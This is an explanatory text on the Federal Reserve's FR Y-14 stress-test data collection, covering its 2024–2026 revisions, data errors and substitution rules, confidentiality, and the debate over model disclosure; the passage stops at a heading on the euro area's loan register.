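The Fed proposed adding five fields on fees to each of the corporate and commercial real estate schedules. One commenter objected that fee arrangements vary too much for banks to report them consistently without a substantial burden, and that supervisors would gain little from the data. The Fed dropped the fields on fees that banks had collected, but kept those on fees that banks charge for closing a loan, for providing a credit facility and for credit that the borrower leaves unused.

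The Fed's reason was that an interest rate can be a poor guide to the price of a loan. The invented manufacturer has a $10 million credit line and has drawn $4 million of it at 7.5%, so it pays $300,000 of interest a year. If the bank also charges 0.5% a year on the unused $6 million and a closing fee of 1% on the whole line, it earns another $130,000 in the first year, which brings its income to 10.75% of the drawn balance. A supervisor who saw only the interest rate could underestimate both the bank's revenue and the risk it was charging for.

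One commenter called nonfinancial covenants ambiguous and wanted no covenant reporting at all, because banks might not keep the information in their financial systems. The Fed limited the covenant field to financial covenants but kept it because it was useful as an early warning.

The Fed dropped its plan to collect amortization data on corporate loans, which would have shown how borrowers are scheduled to repay principal over time. A commenter had said the data would be burdensome and of minimal benefit, and the Fed concluded that it did not need them. It can still see repayments after they happen by comparing balances from one quarter to the next. But two $10 million loans will look alike at first, even if one borrower must repay $1 million a year and the other owes the full amount at the end.

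**Exploratory market shocks.** The Fed sometimes tests trading and counterparty exposures against market shocks other than the one in its main stress test. It proposed requiring banks to submit data for all of these shocks through the FR Y-14. A commenter found the requirement unclear and asked the Fed to limit exploratory shocks to two a year, on the same date as the main shock. The Fed dropped the proposal, citing the burden, and said it did not need the change for now.

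Some of the smaller decisions turned on whether the Fed had chosen a sensible measure or would learn anything new:

| Proposal | Comment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collect an additional counterparty report for December 31 | The figures would differ little from those already submitted for the market shock date | Dropped, because the Fed agreed that the difference was limited |
| Add totals for defaulted mortgages to a portfolio table | The instructions conflicted on whether to include foreclosed homes | Dropped, because the table excludes foreclosed homes and would miss most of the relevant loans |
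| Measure healthcare properties in square feet | The industry measures them by number of beds | Changed to beds |
| Add twelve types of collateral | The new types needed definitions | Adopted without definitions, because the Fed considered the types clear |
| Collect only five years of past retail and revenue data from new filers | One commenter supported the change | Adopted |

The five-year limit saves new filers work but gives the Fed less evidence for its models. A company that starts filing at the end of 2026 would supply records only from about the end of 2021, so the Fed would not see from them how the company's borrowers coped with the job losses of 2020.

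### When commenters ask for more reporting

Commenters sometimes ask the Fed to collect more data, especially when the data could reduce a bank's projected losses. One suggested new fields for credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. A bank that has lent $100 million and bought protection on $60 million has only $40 million at risk if the borrower defaults, provided the seller of the protection can pay. The loan record does not show the protection. The Fed declined to add the fields for now but said it was exploring the effect of such protection.

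The Fed had proposed a separate category in the trading schedule for banks' stakes in some small business investment companies, and commenters asked it to include more of these funds. One commenter also asked the Fed to collect data on how each fund divided its investments between debt and equity, so that it could adjust the loss rate in the stress test. The Fed added a second category to cover most of the remaining funds but did not require banks to report the split.

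These requests can make the test more accurate, because a model that leaves out a real hedge will overstate the loss. But banks have much less reason to ask for a field that would raise their projected losses. If the Fed added only the fields that banks asked for, its data would gradually describe what makes a loan safe better than what makes it risky.

### Supplemental requests

The Fed can also request data outside the regular reports, as it did in 2024 for exploratory market shocks. Dropping the standing requirement therefore does not necessarily mean losing the data. The Fed has also collected data on synthetic securitizations, in which a bank keeps its loans but pays investors to take some of the losses.

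The Fed can limit a supplemental request to the banks and exposures that matter, so it does not have to make every bank report an item each quarter in case the item becomes useful. For example, banks with less than $100 billion in assets do not file the FR Y-14, but the Fed said it could ask them for more information about their lending to nondepository institutions if needed. It also said it might later ask for the debt and equity split of small business investment companies.

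The main drawback of a single request is that the Fed can see how large an exposure is on one date but not how it changed beforehand. The Fed's special requests in 2009 had the same weakness. A bank may also find it expensive to answer an unfamiliar request at short notice, while a field it reports regularly costs less once the bank has automated it.

A supplemental request can serve as a trial for a permanent field. The Fed said its work on synthetic securitizations and similar protection might lead it to propose changes to the FR Y-14. If a trial showed that few banks had a type of exposure, or that banks could not measure it consistently, the Fed could avoid permanently requiring all of them to report it.

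### The 2025 proposal to cut some reporting and add more

In November 2025, before it had finished the 2024 revision, the Federal Reserve published another set of proposed changes to the FR Y-14 as part of a larger proposal to disclose its stress test models. It would remove items it no longer needed for the test and collect others to support its models and cover more risks. The Federal Reserve finalized changes to the stress test on September 30, 2026, and the final reporting requirements may differ from the proposed ones.

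The largest cut was to supporting documents. Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) estimated in a Fed staff memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, that it would remove an average of more than 10,000 pages from the submissions of each company subject to the requirement.

The number of pages is a poor measure of the work saved. A bank that already keeps a 500-page description of a model for its own use can send it to the Fed with little effort, whereas a single new field may require changes to several computer systems. If each of the 10,000 pages took 15 minutes to prepare and check, removing them would save 2,500 hours, or about 11% of the average company's annual burden. At one minute a page, the saving would be less than 1%.

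The Fed would also lose little of the input to its own models, which use data fields rather than written explanations. Those explanations are more useful to staff who want to know why a bank's projection differs from the Fed's.

Some of the proposed changes would replace parts of the 2024 revision. In that revision, the Fed had wanted more data on agreements to share credit card revenue and losses with other companies, such as retailers. Commenters asked which agreements and amounts to include. In May 2026 the Fed dropped this request because it had since proposed a fuller version. It dropped the 2024 request for data on hedges of securities for the same reason, after a commenter said the existing schedule did not fully capture a newer accounting method. The 2025 proposal would also remove some mailing information from the address-matching schedule, as a commenter had requested.

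Overlapping revisions can add to the cost of reporting. A bank that began building a system for the 2024 version of the credit card fields might have had to redesign it for the 2025 version. But if the Fed had adopted the 2024 version just to stay on schedule, banks would have had to change their systems twice.

In their comments on the 2025 proposal, banks also asked for information in return. The proposal would make it easier for the Fed to give a company more detail about its own stress test results. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, wanted the regulation to require the Fed to provide this detail every year. It also urged the Fed and the other bank regulators to consider the stress test together with the rest of their capital requirements. The Fed originally set a comment deadline of January 22, 2026, but later gave February 21 as the deadline for comments on scenario design and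 disclosure.

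## Errors, missing values and resubmissions

The FR Y-14 reports contain so many records that some entries are bound to be wrong, and the right response depends on how the error arose. The invented manufacturer, which has drawn $4 million of its $10 million credit line, can illustrate the four main ways errors arise. An edit check, an automated test for missing, impossible or inconsistent values, catches only some of these errors.

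| Fault | Example | What an edit check can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | The bank leaves the borrower's sales blank although it has the figure | Flags the blank, but can't tell whether the bank has the figure |
| Wrong value | A clerk enters a drawn balance of $40 million | Flags it, because the balance exceeds the $10 million commitment |
| Different reading of the instructions | The bank gives the date it last renewed the loan, while other banks give the original date | Usually misses it, because both dates are possible |
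| Deliberately favourable value | The bank believes the collateral is worth $5 million but reports $7 million | Misses it, because $7 million is plausible |

Checks can miss even a simple typing error. If the clerk had entered $4.4 million for the drawn balance, nothing in the record would have looked odd. A flagged entry may still be correct, because unpaid fees sometimes raise what a borrower owes above the commitment.

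A figure can also change later even if the bank made no mistake. SIFMA and five other trade associations made this point in February 2026 when they opposed moving the stress test's starting date to September 30. Banks estimate items such as taxes and bonuses during the year and settle them at year-end, so a September figure may differ from the final one.

Typing errors tend to make some values too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out over thousands of loans. Differences in how banks interpret an instruction are more troublesome because a bank usually applies its interpretation to every loan, and all the resulting errors may shift its projected losses in the same direction.

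### When the instructions are unclear

The Federal Reserve's instructions cause some of these differences. The Fed settled several of them in its May 2026 notice, including what a bank should enter in the "Workout Type" field when a mortgage borrower is not receiving help. Banks could enter "0" or leave the field empty ("Null" in the notice), and one commenter asked what the difference was.

Under the new rule, "0" means that the borrower completed a workout plan the month before. "Null" covers all later months, as well as loans that have never needed a plan. If a borrower completes a plan in March, the bank reports "0" for April and "Null" from May. If a bank used "0" for every loan without a workout, all those borrowers would appear to have just completed a plan. From May, the borrower who completed a plan looks the same as one who never needed one, so a modeller has to check earlier months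 to tell them apart.

The Fed settled an uncertainty about the unit of measurement for healthcare properties by specifying beds, not square feet. Suppose a bank has lent $10 million on a nursing home with 100 beds and 50,000 square feet. The loan is $100,000 per bed or $200 per square foot, and either figure could help a modeller compare it with similar loans. But a modeller who took the 100 for square feet would calculate $100,000 per square foot. An edit check with a sensible upper limit would catch that, though healthcare properties and offices would need different limits. The new instruction takes effect with the reports for December 31, 2026, and older records may mix the two units.

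The notice also requires banks to classify a credit card as domestic or foreign by the office that issued it, not by the customer's address. Before, if an American office issued a card to a customer in London, one bank might have classified it as domestic and another as foreign.

Number formats for loss given default (LGD) and ZIP codes still differ between schedules. A commenter pointed this out, and the Fed said it would consider it in future revisions. A 40% LGD might appear as 40 in one format and 0.4 in another. If a computer read 0.4 as 0.4%, the projected loss on a $10 million default would be $40,000 instead of $4 million. SIFMA found similar variation in the Fed's model documents, where 50% appears as both "0.50" and "50".

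Banks can ask the Federal Reserve what an instruction means. The Fed answers the bank that asked and regularly publishes summaries of its answers, most recently on July 13, 2026. Until a summary appears, other banks may continue to interpret the instruction differently.

The Federal Reserve has sometimes been slow to answer banks' questions. According to its May 2026 notice, it had 89 outstanding questions and has since answered 76. It sent three back to the banks for clarification, and the other ten were withdrawn by the banks or handled elsewhere. It is now retiring all outstanding questions from before its June 2024 proposal, while later ones stay open. Commenters asked for faster answers and a way to mark urgent questions. The Fed said it was committed to answering sooner and told banks to email it about urgent questions, but it made no other change to the process.

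A bank that asks the Fed about the instructions and gets no answer must report according to its "best understanding" of them. This is probably unavoidable, since the report is still due. But two banks can both follow the rules and report the same loan differently, and the Fed may not find out unless one of them has asked a question.

The Fed's answers to questions do not always remove the confusion. In its 2024 proposal, the Fed said it was addressing an issue raised in a particular question, but it had not published that question, so commenters could not check whether the proposal solved the problem. The Fed published the content in September 2024, after the comment period had closed. In another case, the Fed answered that it would delete a sentence requiring the unpaid balance on a home equity loan to equal its book value in other regulatory filings. The sentence was still in the instructions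 at the time of the 2024 proposal, and the Fed did not propose deleting it until 2025.

The Fed makes mistakes too. Its proposed counterparty form contained two fields on credit default swaps without instructions. When a commenter asked how to fill them in, the Fed replied that it had included them by accident.

### From the bank's accounts to an examination

A bank can catch many errors before it files by comparing its detailed records with its accounts. Suppose it reports $50 billion of business loans on the FR Y-9C, its consolidated return. The loans in the corporate schedule, H.1, total $44 billion. Another $4 billion are small business loans that the bank reports in segments, and $1.5 billion are loans below the $1 million minimum. These add up to $49.5 billion, so the bank still has to explain the remaining $500 million.

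This reconciliation can reveal missing loans and also whole schedules that a bank has left out. A bank might omit a schedule because the Federal Reserve does not tell existing filers when a growing portfolio has become large enough to report. Edit checks within the missing schedule would not catch the omission, because there would be no entries to test. But reconciliation reveals little about the details of each loan. If a bank reported every credit score 30 points too high, its balances would still match its accounts.

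Totals can also differ because the forms present the same item differently. Until the latest revision, the FR Y-14A, FR Y-14Q and FR Y-9C differed in how they presented provisions for credit that borrowers had not yet drawn. The Fed changed the FR Y-14 forms after a commenter pointed this out.

Edit checks come next, and some test a single entry, for example by checking that a date is possible. Others compare entries within a record or from one month to the next. For instance, a mortgage borrower's credit score at origination should not change from 645 to 654, but the unpaid balance should normally change each month.

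Stricter checks find more errors but also flag more correct records, which the bank then spends time reviewing. Suppose a bank reports a million mortgages, and 1,000 of the records contain an error. If the checks catch 60% of the errors and wrongly flag 0.5% of the correct records, they flag 600 records with errors and about 5,000 without. Only about one in nine flagged records contains an error, and the checks still miss 400 errors.

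People have to decide whether a flagged entry is an error. The Federal Reserve tells banks to take questions about edit checks to their analyst at one of the twelve regional Reserve Banks, because the question-and-answer system is only for interpreting the instructions. Suppose a check flags a drawn balance that jumped from $4 million to $9 million in one quarter. The bank might explain that the borrower bought another company, and the entry would stand. If the bank finds that it added a payment instead of subtracting it, it needs to correct the report.

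In its 2019 policy statement, the Federal Reserve said it would continue to notify companies of deficient data and give them a chance to correct it. The Federal Reserve's instructions also require companies in its programme for the largest and most complex banks to report material errors, omissions and weaknesses in their internal controls as they identify them.

Correcting the newest report is enough to fix a bank's own loss estimate, but the Fed also uses old records to estimate its models. Suppose 5% of credit card accounts default in a recession at every bank, but a faulty system at one bank, which has a fifth of all accounts, records only half of its defaults. The industry's default rate would then appear to be 4.5%, and a model based on it would understate losses by about a tenth at every bank. To remove the error, the bank would have to resubmit years of monthly reports, or the Fed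 would have to leave that bank's records out of the model.

A bank that has to resubmit its capital plan generally also has to provide a revised FR Y-14A, the annual form, according to the Federal Reserve. Some additional filings are not corrections. For example, a bank that pays out more to shareholders than it had planned must make an "incremental" submission of its capital instruments schedule, even if nothing in the schedule has changed.

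After the results come out, a bank that disagrees with its stress capital buffer has 15 calendar days to ask the Fed to reconsider it. SIFMA wants 15 business days, which would give banks about another week to work out whether a surprising result comes from their data, the Fed's model or the scenario.

In September 2015, the Fed proposed requiring a senior officer at each of the largest companies to attest to the reports. The Fed said that banks generally followed the instructions, but that it had found material inaccuracies in previous stress test cycles (Federal Reserve, 2015). It wanted to make banks more accountable for their data and get them to improve their internal controls.

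The chief financial officer, or someone equally senior, must sign a cover page for the annual, quarterly and monthly forms. This requirement applies to companies under the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee (LISCC), which oversees the supervision of the largest and most complex firms, and began with the reports of December 31, 2016. The Federal Reserve (2016) proposed that it also apply, from a year later, to the American holding companies of foreign banks in the LISCC programme.

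The Clearing House's *TCH Submits FR Y-14 Comment Letter* (2015) summarises a request from several trade groups to delay parts of the attestation requirement until April 2018, namely those on internal controls and the material correctness of the data. The groups asked to delay the whole requirement until then for foreign banks, which also had to set up new American holding companies. They also wanted to qualify the officer's statement that the reports followed the instructions, which was reasonable because some instructions could be read in more than one way.

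The Federal Reserve estimated that its proposed changes would add 54,924 hours a year to the 774,937 that banks already spent on the reports, an increase of 7%, mostly because of attestation. The chief financial officer who signs the attestation cannot check millions of records personally, so the bank has to test its systems and have lower-level managers confirm their own parts.

By signing, the officer acknowledges that a "knowing and willful" misrepresentation or omission of a material fact is fraud and may lead to prosecution. An honest mistake does not meet that standard. The threat of prosecution is most useful against the fourth fault, a deliberately favourable value, especially when the entry is a matter of fact rather than judgment. If an officer knowingly reports that a borrower is up to date when the ledger shows the borrower is three months behind, the ledger is strong evidence.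 It is much harder to prove that someone did not believe an optimistic internal rating or collateral value.

Examiners can review the work behind a bank's signed report. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC capital program operating manual* (2026) describes an annual review of capital planning across the largest banks. The review generally focuses on how reliable the banks' stress projections are, the controls around them and how each bank governs the process. Other examinations cover each bank's most material capital risks.

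Even a small sample of records can reveal widespread errors. If 3% of a bank's loans have a wrong balance, an examiner who compares 100 randomly chosen records with the loan files has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is about 10%. Sampling is much better at finding widespread errors than rare ones, and widespread errors also tend to matter most for a bank's projected losses. But if the examiner misreads the reporting instructions in the same way as the bank, a wrong definition applied consistently will look correct.

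### What the Fed uses when it lacks good data

A stress test cannot wait until every record is right. The Federal Reserve's Stress Testing Policy Statement therefore tells its modellers what to do with missing or erroneous data, depending on how serious the problem is:

- If a bank has not provided a model input as required, or has reported it wrongly, the Fed assigns a conservative value based on the data from all the banks.
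- If the data are so poor that the Fed cannot run its model on a portfolio or segment, it may assign a conservative rate to the whole of it. The policy's example is the 90th percentile loss rate, or the 10th percentile rate for revenue before loan losses.

This was the policy as of mid-August 2026. The treatment may have changed when the Federal Reserve finalized its stress test changes that September.

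Suppose the Fed can model car loans at 11 banks and projects these loss rates, from lowest to highest: 3%, 3.5%, 4%, 4.5%, 5%, 5.5%, 6%, 6.5%, 7.5%, 9% and 12%. The 90th percentile is 9%, the second highest. A twelfth bank has $20 billion of car loans but submits unusable data, so the Fed applies the 9% rate and projects a loss of $1.8 billion.

If good data would have produced a 4% rate, the bank's projected loss would have been $0.8 billion, so the poor data added $1 billion to its loss in the test. With $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, the extra loss lowers the bank's projected capital ratio by 0.5 percentage points before tax. The bank therefore has a strong incentive to correct its records.

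But suppose its loans are very risky and good data would have produced a 12% rate, for a loss of $2.4 billion. The substitute rate then lowers the bank's calculated loss by $600 million. The same problem can arise with a single field. If the Fed replaced missing credit scores with 600, a bank would benefit from leaving out a score of 550. A high substitute rate encourages most banks to report properly, but it can reward the few with the riskiest loans for not doing so.

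The Fed could remove most of this advantage by using the highest loss rate instead of the 90th percentile. But that would penalize a bank with safe loans even more for a computer fault, and one unusual bank could set the rate for everyone. The policy gives the 90th percentile only as an example, so the Fed has some freedom to choose a higher rate if it suspects a bank is hiding something. A bank that deliberately withheld data would also risk an examination, and its chief financial officer might have signed the report.

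Banks are allowed to leave some fields blank, and the substitution policy applies only when a bank fails to provide an input as required. A bank that never collected a private fund's short-term debt may therefore face no penalty in the model.

The Fed is less severe with immaterial portfolios, which are too small for a bank to have to report in detail. It applies the median loss rate among the banks for which it can calculate one. In the car loan example, the median is 5.5%, so a bank with an immaterial $4 billion portfolio would have a projected loss of $220 million. If its own loans would have produced a 3% rate, it could reduce the projected loss to $120 million by reporting them voluntarily. A bank whose loans would have produced a 12% rate has a projected loss $260 million lower if it doesn't report them. The Fed accepts this distortion in return for less reporting, and the size limits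 keep it fairly small.

A bank with poor data also cannot improve its result by sending the Fed a separate analysis, however persuasive. The policy bars additional data from one or a few banks unless the Fed can collect comparable data from every bank with a material exposure. Without this rule, banks would volunteer evidence only when it reduced their projected losses.

Banks have said little against the substitution policy. When the Federal Reserve asked for comments on it before 2019, it received none specifically about missing data. One commenter asked the Fed to tell banks about deficiencies in their data, and the Fed replied that it already did. The Fed also planned to publish the conservative loss rates it applied to portfolios it could not model.

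More recently, banks have objected that the requirements are unclear. SIFMA argues that the law entitles a regulated company to know what the rules require, and asks the Fed for clearer definitions of the data in its models and of the filters it applies to that data. This is a fair criticism of the substitution policy when the instructions are ambiguous. A bank might wait a year for an answer, follow its best understanding and turn out to be wrong, and the policy would still count its data as reported "erroneously". However, if the Fed used an average value whenever a bank claimed to have misunderstood, banks with bad loans would have a reason to make that claim. Giving the bank time to correct its report before the Fed substitutes a value solves most of the problem, if someone notices the error in time.

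### Errors with consequences

The best-known reporting error in the stress tests was Bank of America's. In April 2014, a month after the Fed accepted its capital plan, the bank disclosed that it had overstated its regulatory capital by about $4 billion. The mistake involved notes it had taken over when it bought the investment bank Merrill Lynch in 2009. The rules let the bank ignore certain losses on these notes while they were outstanding, but it failed to deduct the losses once the notes matured.

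The Fed made Bank of America suspend a planned $4 billion share buyback and an increase in its quarterly dividend from one cent to five cents, and told it to submit a new capital plan. In August 2014 the Fed accepted a revised plan that kept the dividend increase but dropped the buyback. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the bank $7.65 million in September 2014 for failures in its controls and records.

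The error affected data that the bank had submitted for the stress test, but it concerned the bank's starting capital, not individual loan records. The bank had misapplied the rule for several years before it discovered the problem itself.

In October 2020, the Fed ordered Citigroup to improve its risk management, internal controls and data quality, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined its main bank $400 million. In July 2024, the two regulators imposed another $135.6 million in fines, including $60.6 million from the Fed, because Citigroup had made too little progress. The orders covered data management across the company, so they are not evidence that any particular FR Y-14 entry was wrong. But a bank with weak data systems will have trouble producing accurate regulatory reports of any kind.

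In August 2024, the Fed lowered Goldman Sachs's stress capital buffer from 6.4% to 6.2% after the bank disputed the treatment of its historical data and provided more information about certain past expenses. The Fed projects a bank's revenue and expenses from past figures, partly taken from the FR Y-14Q, so an unusual cost can raise projected expenses even if it is unlikely to recur. The change reduced Goldman's capital requirement by $200 million for every $100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

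Morgan Stanley won a larger reduction in 2025, from 5.1% to 4.3%, because the Fed had assumed losses in its model that were too high on loans that banks record at market value. The bank's data were not at fault, so no edit check or resubmission could have corrected the error.

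## Who may see the data and who can check the Fed

The Fed can use FR Y-14 records to check large banks. It publishes each bank's stress test results but not the records behind them, so outsiders can't fully check the Fed's work. They can see that it projected a 9% loss on business loans, but they can't compare that figure with the loans themselves.

### Why the records are secret

The law generally bars publication of FR Y-14 reports because they are confidential supervisory information. Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts reports that banks prepare for their supervisors. Other exemptions protect business secrets and personal privacy. The Fed's rules also forbid a bank from releasing confidential supervisory information without permission. A bank may still tell investors about its loans, because those rules don't cover records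 it keeps for its own business.

Removing borrowers' names would not be enough to protect their privacy. The record for the invented Phoenix mortgage from earlier includes the amount ($240,000), the ZIP code and the month the lender made the loan. County property records often show the date and amount of a mortgage next to the borrower's name. If only one mortgage matched, anyone could learn that this borrower had a credit score of 645 and later lost the house.

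Companies face a different risk. If suppliers saw that a bank had downgraded a manufacturer, they might demand payment in advance and push the manufacturer closer to default.

Publication could also hurt the banks. If rival traders knew that a bank would lose $1.5 million for every 0.01-point rise in the BBB spread, they could sell bonds before the bank had to. And if a bank's ratings of its borrowers suddenly worsened, depositors with more than the insured $250,000 might withdraw their money, even if the bank had plenty of capital.

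The arguments about traders and depositors weaken with time, since five-year-old trading positions would hardly help a rival and are unlikely to start a run, but the privacy argument holds for much longer. The danger of a run is also a weaker reason for hiding results than for hiding raw records. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, worked at the Treasury during the 2009 stress test and describes it in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) as an attempt to reverse a loss of confidence in the banks. The Fed published the test's results for that purpose.

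### Who has access

Fed staff can use the records if they need them for supervision, modelling or research. The Fed can also share them with other agencies, such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which must keep them confidential.

| Who | Individual records | The Fed's models | Stress test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed staff | Yes, if their work requires it | Yes | Yes |
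| Other bank regulators | If the Fed shares them | Published documents | Published results, and more if the Fed shares it |
| A bank that files | Only its own | Published documents | Published results, and some further detail on its own |
| Outside researchers and the public | No | Published documents | Published results |

When the Fed shares the data, other agencies can also produce analysis that outsiders cannot check. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used credit card data from the FR Y-14M to compare issuers' income from late fees with their spending on collecting overdue debts. In 2024 it issued a rule that would have cut most late fees to $8. Card issuers had objected that they could not check the Bureau's analysis without the data. A court struck down the rule in 2025 for other reasons.

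Fed staff also do not see the name of a corporate borrower who is a person, because the bank enters "Individual" instead. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve extended this masking to the new fields on financial sponsors, after a commenter pointed out that a sponsor can be a person. Masking protects wealthy investors' privacy, but it may prevent the Fed from noticing that one person controls several borrowers.

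The monthly form identifies household loans by number, not by the borrower's name. But the Fed needs property addresses to match two loans on the same house, and an address can reveal the borrower's name. Households' privacy therefore depends heavily on controlling who can open the files.

### The dispute over nonbank borrowers

One commenter on the 2024 proposal strongly supported collecting the accounts of nondepository financial institutions, such as private credit funds, and asked the Fed to publish the data in the interest of financial stability. The Fed declined, saying that the reports were confidential and that it did not expect to disclose information about an individual institution's activities, because the information was sensitive.

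The commenter had a point. Suppose a private credit fund has borrowed $500 million from each of four banks. Each bank knows about its own loan, and the fund may tell its investors about all four, but other lenders and investors may not know that it owes $2 billion. If they did, they might charge the fund more or lend it less before it got into trouble. But publishing the fund's accounts could also cause trouble if its lenders all refused to renew their loans after one bad quarter.

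Totals for each type of fund would avoid most of this danger. The Fed's refusal concerns individual institutions, so it doesn't rule out such totals. The public FR Y-9C now divides each bank's lending to these borrowers into five categories. But totals can still reveal too much if only a few banks contribute. If two banks had lent a combined $3 billion to one type of fund, either could subtract its own loans to find the other's. Totals also can't show whether the lending is spread over 100 funds or concentrated in three, which matters a great deal for financial stability.

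### What outsiders can now check

Until recently, the Fed also kept many details of its models secret. According to American Banker, it worried that full disclosure would make the stress test a poorer guide to how banks would cope with an unexpected shock. In October 2025, it published the equations, variables and coefficients of each model for public comment.

Anyone can now run an invented loan through those equations, and a bank can run its real loans and compare the results with the Fed's. But the Fed estimated many of the coefficients from the whole industry's confidential records. Suppose a published model implies that each percentage point of unemployment adds 0.5 points to the credit card default rate. An outsider can calculate that a 5.5-point rise in unemployment adds 2.75 points. If the records actually support an effect of 0.7 points, the correct figure is 3.85 points, but checking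 the Fed's arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

In December 2025 the Fed also released the projected paths for the 2025 test under both the old and the proposed models, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025). These paths are for all banks combined, so if a new model raised one bank's losses by $5 billion and lowered another's by the same amount, the combined path would not change.

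### The September 2026 rules

On September 30, 2026, the Fed's Board voted 6 to 1 to make this kind of disclosure routine, as Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported. It adopted two rules, both largely similar to what it had proposed in 2025. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, a Brazilian news report, summarises their main provisions:

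- Every year the Fed must invite public comment on the test's scenarios and on any material changes to its models.
- Banks with large trading books will face two global market shocks each year, and the Fed will use whichever causes the bank the larger loss.
- From 2028, the Fed will average a bank's two most recent annual results when it sets the stress capital buffer, if the bank took part in both tests.

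The 2025 proposal also required the Fed to publish documentation of its models every year. The Fed expects the changes to reduce the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total. Part of the reduction comes simply from averaging two years of results. A bank whose results would give it a buffer of 3% one year and 5% the next will have a buffer of 4%. But a bank that has become much riskier will not face the full increase in its buffer for another year.

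How often the public can comment on the models depends on which changes count as "material". The proposal used thresholds of 20 and 10 basis points (0.2 and 0.1 percentage points), according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), though the final rule may differ. A change of 0.09 percentage points would fall below both, yet for a bank with $300 billion of risk-weighted assets it would equal $270 million of capital. The banks asked the Fed to seek comment on every model change, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations recommend revisions to Fed stress test proposal* (2026). That would include changes below the thresholds, but the Fed would then need months to make even a trivial correction.

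The rules do not give the public access to the loan records. The public can see an equation's coefficients and comment on it, but cannot re-estimate it or test a different one on the same data.

### The banks' case for disclosure

The stress test sets a legal requirement worth billions of dollars to some banks, so they argue that they should be able to see and contest how the Fed calculates it. In December 2024, industry groups sued the Fed in a federal court in Ohio, seeking more transparency and a chance to comment. They dropped the case on December 3, 2026, after the Fed finalized its new stress-test rules (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

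Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, agrees with much of their argument. She criticised the test for limited transparency, volatile results and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The last complaint is somewhat overstated, since Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley won lower buffers by asking the Fed to reconsider. But they had to appeal to the same institution that made the estimate, without access to its full models.

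Disclosure can also improve the models. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reports that when the Fed kept existing buffers in place until 2027, Bowman said public feedback would give it a chance to correct deficiencies first. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports that two provisions of the final framework came from public comments.

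### The case that disclosure weakens the test

Barr cast the only vote against the final rules. He said they would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience, and leave the country relying on a test that lacked credibility. He had already opposed the proposal in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), where he predicted overly optimistic results, partly because the Fed would make less cautious modelling choices and partly because banks would game the test.

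A bank can game the Fed's model without reporting anything false. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a recession, but the model projects 8% for one and 4% for the other. A bank that has seen the model can move $10 billion from the first kind to the second. Its projected loss falls by $400 million, although its real risk is unchanged. If many banks did this, they would all end up holding the loans whose losses the model underestimates.

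Publishing scenarios early creates a similar opportunity. The Fed proposed its 2026 scenarios on October 24, 2025, and the test started from banks' positions on December 31, so banks had 68 days to adjust. The 2026 results did not affect banks' buffers, but the Board decided this only in February 2026, after the 68 days had passed. The Fed can prevent most of this in future tests by using banks' positions from a date before it publishes the scenarios. Using the worse of two market shocks also makes it harder for a bank to benefit from preparing for only one.

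Barr's other objection is that public comment makes the test slow to change. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), he cites the Fed's decision to keep the existing buffers until 2027 as evidence that this is already happening. That freeze was partly a result of switching to the new system, so it does not prove that every later change will take as long. But if a risk appears a few months before a test, the Fed may well not have time to propose a model change, read the comments and adopt it.

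The comments may also be one-sided, which seems to me the more serious problem.

 

Banks have the records and the motive to find errors that overstate their losses. Hardly anyone else outside the Fed has the records to find errors that understate them. Suppose the models contain ten errors, five that each add $1 billion to projected losses and five that each subtract $1 billion, so that the total is right. If banks report the first five and the Fed corrects them, the total will be $5 billion too low, even though every correction was justified.

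Some critics would stop using the test to set capital requirements automatically, which would remove the motive for gaming it. Barr suggested separating the test from capital requirements in a September 2025 speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants supervisors to use the test flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Fed could then keep its models private with less unfairness to the banks. But it would need another way to set capital, and a supervisor's judgement can be even harder for outsiders to check than an equation.

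### Partial remedies

Since 2019 the Fed has published projected loss rates for portfolios of hypothetical loans. A researcher can run another model on the same loans and ask the Fed to explain any large difference, such as a projected loss of 9% where the Fed projects 5%. Now that the coefficients of the Fed's models are public, outsiders can calculate many such rates themselves. These comparisons don't show which model would better predict losses on real loans.

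Outsiders can use other data for some loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac publish performance records for millions of mortgages, showing only the first three digits of each ZIP code to protect borrowers. A researcher could use these records to test the Fed's mortgage model, though they leave out many of the loans banks keep, such as very large ones. No public source covers ordinary bank loans to private companies in similar detail.

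Fed staff who do not build the supervisory models validate them, and a council of outside academics has advised on that process since 2012. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 15 recommendations on the stress tests. It found that the Fed had applied its standards for managing model risk to individual models but not to the whole system of models. This gap was important because errors in separate models can add up. Outsiders relying on published results would have had trouble finding it.

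Researchers can use loan-level records to test the assumptions behind the rules. Jin and colleagues used FR Y-14 records to measure how much banks disagree about the same borrower. Behn and colleagues used confidential German loan records to show that banks' risk estimates were too low under rules that regulators had approved. University researchers usually need a co-author inside the central bank for this work, so the central bank influences who can study it. The Fed could reduce this dependence by letting approved outsiders analyse the records in a secure facility and checking their results for private information before release. The US Census Bureau already gives researchers access to confidential data in this way.

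### The euro area's loan register

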